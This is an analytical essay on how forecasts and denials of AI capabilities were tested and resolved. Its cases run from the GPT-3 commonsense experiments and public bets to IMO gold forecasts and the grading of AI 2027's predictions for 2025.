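The article printed six failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists the full set of 157 results from about 80 prompts, most of them run under two settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without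 recording how many. The results therefore don't show how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

AI Dungeon had given poor answers to the prompts that remained after the screening, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the recorded runs. Many of the failures in the game must have been due to its settings, the text it added or bad luck.

At least two of the six printed failures had the same weakness, because GPT-3 failed under only one of the two settings. The settings differed mainly in temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. At temperature zero, GPT-3 said to saw the door in half, but under the other setting it said to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. On a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it succeeded at temperature zero and failed under the other setting. The article printed only the failure from each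 pair, though Marcus and Davis disclosed the successes in their online list. The grape juice answer was wrong under both settings.

Testing a model at temperature zero can be misleading, even though it seems the fairest choice because it removes luck. A comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* points out that if the model's most probable continuation is wrong, it will give that wrong answer every time. With some randomness and a method for ranking the candidate answers, the same model might nearly always be right.

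### Gwern's remark and the reply to it

Gwern Branwen, who had experimented with GPT-3 since June 2020, re-ran several reported failures and got correct answers by changing the prompt or the settings. He concluded that sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't, and that what matters is whether any prompt works. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) likewise argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

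Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when they turned it into a multiple-choice question about whether the mixture was dangerous. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a good argument that GPT-3 was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The correct answer is also only weak evidence that the model had the knowledge, because a guess between the two options would have been right half the time.

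A tester who tries many prompts can also select the successes. One forum user needed about 20 attempts to get GPT-3 to answer that four plates with two cookies each hold eight cookies, and even then the model first wrote that there were four. A model that can't multiply but has a one-in-ten chance of writing "eight" on each attempt would write it at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time.

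Gwern's remark is therefore right about logic, but a success shows that the model has an ability only if it is unlikely to be a lucky guess and the tester didn't put the answer in the prompt. The tester can make sure of this by finding a prompt that works on a few practice questions, then using it unchanged on new ones and counting every answer. A long run of failures under good conditions is also useful evidence, because it limits how high the success rate can be, by the 3/n bound.

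### The re-runs of 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had replaced the original GPT-3 with improved versions, and several people went back to the published failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless statistical correlation. GPT-3 had earlier invented various explanations for it, but now gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason. This raised the suspicion that OpenAI had corrected well-known mistakes by hand.

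In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander tested whether GPT-3 did better than its predecessor, GPT-2, only because particular answers had been corrected by hand. He gave GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020, each with a similar prompt of his own. By his count, GPT-3 answered between five and seven of the original nine correctly. It also did well on his versions, which corrections to the original prompts shouldn't have helped with.

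Alexander then tried the six prompts that had failed in the 2020 article. The new model answered four of them well: the grape juice, the table, the cigarette and a question about clothes left at a dry cleaner's. He gave it half credit for its answer about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. It still failed on a story about buying a present for a boy called Jack, which Marcus and Davis had taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis.

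The critics Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their examples through the new version and found a much smaller improvement (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022).

| Run | Answers | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They objected that Alexander had retested only past failures, so he could have found improvement but not deterioration. Their example of deterioration was a question about how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

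Another problem with retesting only failed prompts is that the model will pass some by luck. If the model had not improved and still had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, it would get at least four of six old failures right about one time in four. Alexander's six prompts are therefore weak evidence of progress by themselves.

But the larger test can't show that progress was small. With samples of this size, a measured rise of five points is consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about 18. Davis and Marcus also graded strictly, and they noted that the new version's mistakes were subtler and its answers much less bizarre. Anyone who cared about how bad the wrong answers were would have seen more improvement than the table shows.

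The frog question also shows why it matters which systems count. Under Ana's any-system rule, the 2020 success still counts after the newer version fails, if it was more than luck. Chandra can use only the systems on sale, and might no longer have one that can answer the question.

Davis carried out two more sets of tests that summer. A forum user had claimed that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a third possible answer and reported every question he ran with that prompt. GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable. It failed, for example, when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence.

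In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) tried telling GPT-3 to think step by step, an instruction that had improved its scores on some benchmarks. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and the model allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow. When he asked instead *whether* the cow would ever be alive again, the model correctly said never. The first wording assumes that the cow will come back, so the failure may partly reflect the model's tendency to go along with a question's assumptions. Davis wrote that he had chosen these examples partly for their failures, so they can't show how often the model fails.

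In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus stood by the 2020 verdict. He accepted that newer models were more likely to answer correctly and had fixed some of the examples, but argued that he and Davis could still easily find new failures of every kind they had described. Particular failures had disappeared by 2022, which is what Alexander was asking about, but Marcus was asking whether failures of the same kind remained, and they did.

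Marcus also limited his claim to large language models on their own, and made an exception for hybrids that combine them with hand-written rules and symbols. A model that writes and runs a program might therefore not clearly refute his claim, because he could call the model and its program together a hybrid.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given a day with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He could have won this bet against a model that was right 95% of the time, since a day is long enough for hundreds of questions. A better test of these abilities would have fixed a set of new questions and a pass mark in advance.

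Anyone who thinks the best models of late 2026 still make the mistakes of 2022 can check in a few minutes.

### A bet on image generation

The same article traces Alexander's three-year bet about AI-generated images to his attempt to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which easily confused the parts of a request. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor thought the failures showed that such systems lacked an internal model of the world, and believed that truly solving the problem would require solving AI as a whole.

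Alexander expected most of the mistakes to disappear, while Vitor's prediction was about a complete solution. If the next generator had got nine requests in ten right, each could have claimed to be correct. To bet, they had to choose particular pictures and a standard for judging them, which made the question easier to settle but narrower than their disagreement about understanding.

Alexander claimed an early win using a model that few people could try. Readers objected, and the two bettors settled the bet only later. Under the any-system rule, a model counts no matter how few people can use it, but limited access makes the evidence harder to check because outsiders can't repeat the prompts, see how many pictures the tester threw away, or try a slightly different request.

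Progress on the general problem took longer than a few months. In December 2024, Davis and Marcus were still reporting image generators' "persistent trouble" with parts and how they fit together, according to the list in Davis, *Reports on Informal Experiments*. They choose examples to expose weaknesses, so their reports don't show how often the generators failed, but they do suggest that the weakness Vitor pointed to lasted more than two years.

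### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote down his own forecasts and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which is tied to their disagreement, quotes both. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that the AI would solve the hardest problem, and described how to decide which problem that was.

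Yudkowsky had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a separate proposal for an AI that wins gold, but then noticed that it required developers to open-source the AI before the first day of the contest. He complained that such a requirement could lead to a "no" even if the technical capability existed, and said his forecast was about the capability. In effect, he rejected a public-model rule in favour of the any-system rule.

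The market would resolve yes if either of the two men who disagreed acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader worried that they might say the prediction had come true in spirit but not under the exact terms of the bet, which would leave the market without a clear answer.

Before the 2025 contest, traders argued whether OpenAI's newest models could qualify by solving the problems from 2024. One thought this should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never been exposed to them. Another replied that Christiano had specified an AI built before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

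His rule may exclude genuine successes, because a model trained in December 2024 that solved the July problems without having seen them would have shown the same skill. Christiano accepted this risk to get evidence that people could trust. Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data to check for the problems, but a model built before the contest can't have memorised them.

The rule didn't require anyone to release the model. A trader asked why the market stayed open until December if only models from before July could qualify. Another explained that a company might build a model before the contest, win gold with it, and announce the result months later. He thought such a model should count if Christiano and Yudkowsky were satisfied that it hadn't seen the problems.

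In July 2025, within a week of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither model was open source, so neither met the Grand Challenge's condition, but Christiano's rule did not require a release. Both models missed the sixth problem, which was the hardest by his procedure. They therefore reached gold, which he had given an 8% chance, but did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given 4%.

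The gold medals favour Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by only a factor of two, because Yudkowsky gave them a 16% chance and Christiano gave them 8%. Their Brier penalties are about 0.71 and 0.85 respectively. A single event can't show which of them is better at forecasting AI.

### Bets with several conditions

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI researchers, offered to bet against people with short timelines, meaning people who expected extremely powerful AI within a few years. Their offer used a list of milestones and two dates, 2026 and 2030. The milestones on mathematics, programming and general knowledge were:

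- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of exam questions
- more than 90% on MATH, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer
- a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, if it is clear that the questions weren't in the training data

Others concerned a robot that handles dishes, Tesla's self-driving software and the size of the largest training run. For the benchmarks, a group of models working together could count, which is closer to Ana's rule than to Boris's.

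The conditions on evidence exclude some results that people might cite against Barnett and Besiroglu. For example, GPT-4 used code to get its 2023 score on MATH, so the rule against calculators would have excluded that score even if it had been above 90%. The 2025 Olympiad results are less clear-cut because the models were unreleased. They met the condition if it required only a gold medal, but not if the bet adopted the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement along with its name.

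One reader who sided with Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that AI wouldn't win the gold medal by 2026 or even by 2030. This prediction failed in 2025 if it covers any AI system, but it could still come true if it covers only open-source ones. The same reader thought 90% on MATH might be possible if people could work on the prompts, but believed the humans would then be supplying the common sense. Which systems the reader's denial covers depends on whether elicitation, such as work on prompts, reveals an ability or adds one.

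The reader objected mainly to the speed required of the robot, which had to take clean dishes out of a dishwasher and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person needs. The reader expected a robot to succeed by 2030 if there were no speed limit and the dishwasher and cabinet were known in advance. Quoting this later as "robots won't be able to put away dishes" would turn a narrow denial into a much broader one.

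The condition on training runs could be hard to verify. It required a "credible estimate" that a company had used more than 10³⁰ operations, or computing hardware that would cost a billion dollars to rent, to train a single model. Companies often keep these figures private, so the event could happen without anyone being able to show it, and the two sides could reach different but reasonable estimates.

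Marcus has a newer bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about which tasks on a list AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet has more than a year left, so a task that AI hasn't yet done doesn't count as a win for Marcus.

### A forecaster who hadn't looked very hard

Some people who make public predictions later grade them publicly. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives "probably D" to the forecaster's own prediction that an AI-written post would get at least 30 upvotes on the forum LessWrong in 2022. The forecaster hadn't seen such a post but admitted, "I didn't look very hard."

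The author noticed no qualifying post, but could easily have missed one. A post obviously written by AI would probably have attracted attention, but one good enough to earn 30 upvotes might have passed as human. If there was a 50% chance that a qualifying post existed, and a 30% chance that the author would have noticed it if it did, then not noticing one lowers the probability that one existed only to about 41%, so "unknown" would have been a better grade.

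The author nearly made the same mistake with a prediction that by 2023 AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of prompting. The author couldn't remember an example, so assumed the prediction had failed. A search then turned up *Death of an Author*, a short novel supposedly more than 95% written by ChatGPT, and the author changed the grade to A+.

That grade is too generous. As a reader pointed out, the novel's human author had guided the model extensively, whereas the prediction allowed only a page of prompting. The search showed that AI had produced most of a book's text, but not that it could do so under the prediction's conditions. "Unknown" would again have been the right grade unless somebody tested a model with only a page of prompting.

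Another prediction was that AI would be able to play a randomly chosen game from Steam, an online game shop, and earn at least one achievement most of the time. If nobody tried, the prediction would still count as correct if it was "obvious" that AI could do it. The author gave this an F because it was neither happening nor obviously possible by the end of 2023, and still didn't seem fully possible in 2025. The failure for 2023 is convincing, because no system of that time was close to playing arbitrary games. The remark about 2025 is an untested negative claim, since the author mentions no attempt.

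The author also considered whether AI had written a New York Times bestseller in 2024, and thought it implausible that no bestselling author had used AI for help. Some may well have, though writers have reasons to hide it. But helping with a book isn't the same as writing one, so the D+ is fair for the prediction as worded, even though nobody knows how much of any bestseller came from AI.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

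*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The organisation's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year, and estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

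The 65% depends partly on how the graders combined their results. Averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the graders didn't want that topic to dominate the result. Their choice is reasonable, but the 65% is not a precise measurement.

The most uncertain category was how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* had assumed a speed-up for early 2025 and predicted that it would grow. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

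This can distort the grade. Suppose the forecasters believed that AI was already speeding up research by 10% in January and predicted 30% by December, but later conclude that the true figures were zero and 10%. By the revised figures, AI's contribution grew by 10 percentage points, half the predicted 20. But the revised December figure is the same as the original January estimate, so comparing those two shows no growth. Graders should use the growth to judge how fast AI improved and the level to judge how close it is to automating research.

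Neither figure is well measured. METR's trial covered programmers working on open-source software with tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent reported coding twice as fast, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Research also speeds up less than coding does, because researchers have to wait for computing power.

For coding time horizons, the graders knew the current measurement but had two versions of the forecast to compare it with. Progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from their 2025 model. The graph they had published with the scenario contained an error and showed faster growth, and progress was only 0.66 times that pace. Readers who had relied on the graph could fairly grade the forecast by it, but the corrected trajectory is a better test of the model's reasoning.

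One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The faulty tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may have made 85% unrealistic, but they don't explain why the best score was about ten points lower.

The graders also judged that no leading company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they stressed how uncertain this was. As with Barnett and Besiroglu's condition on training runs, a company could have carried out such a run without the graders knowing.

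### What the disputes were about

These cases differ in what it would have taken to settle them.

| Case | Main source of disagreement | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's common sense | Evidence and wording | New questions, a fixed prompt and a pass mark agreed in advance |
| Alexander's early claim about images | System | A rule on whether a model with restricted access counts |
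| Olympiad gold | System | A date by which the model must exist, and a rule on release |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's gold medal | Wording | A statement of which Grand Challenge rules apply |
| The upvoted forum post | Evidence | A proper search |
| The AI-written book | Wording and evidence | A trial with one page of prompting |
| AI's speed-up of research in *AI 2027* | Evidence | Repeated measurements by the same method |

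More testing would have helped in only some of these cases. Traders were unsure whether an unreleased model counted, and testing on a hundred more Olympiad problems wouldn't have settled that because it depended on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project needed to find out how much AI was speeding up research, which required measurement rather than better wording.

Several claims that AI could not do something, or would not progress as fast as predicted, held up. GPT-3 was still unreliable about everyday situations in June 2022, as Marcus and Davis had said. People who doubted that progress in 2025 would match the predictions in *AI 2027* were right about most of the measured quantities, though revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Christiano's low probability that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem looks reasonable, since two models strong enough for gold failed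 to solve it in 2025.

Nobody can use these few cases to estimate how often such denials are wrong. The cases are famous because well-known people disagreed about them in public, and a denial is more likely to become famous if a striking success later contradicts it. When a denial still holds five years later, usually nobody writes an article about it.
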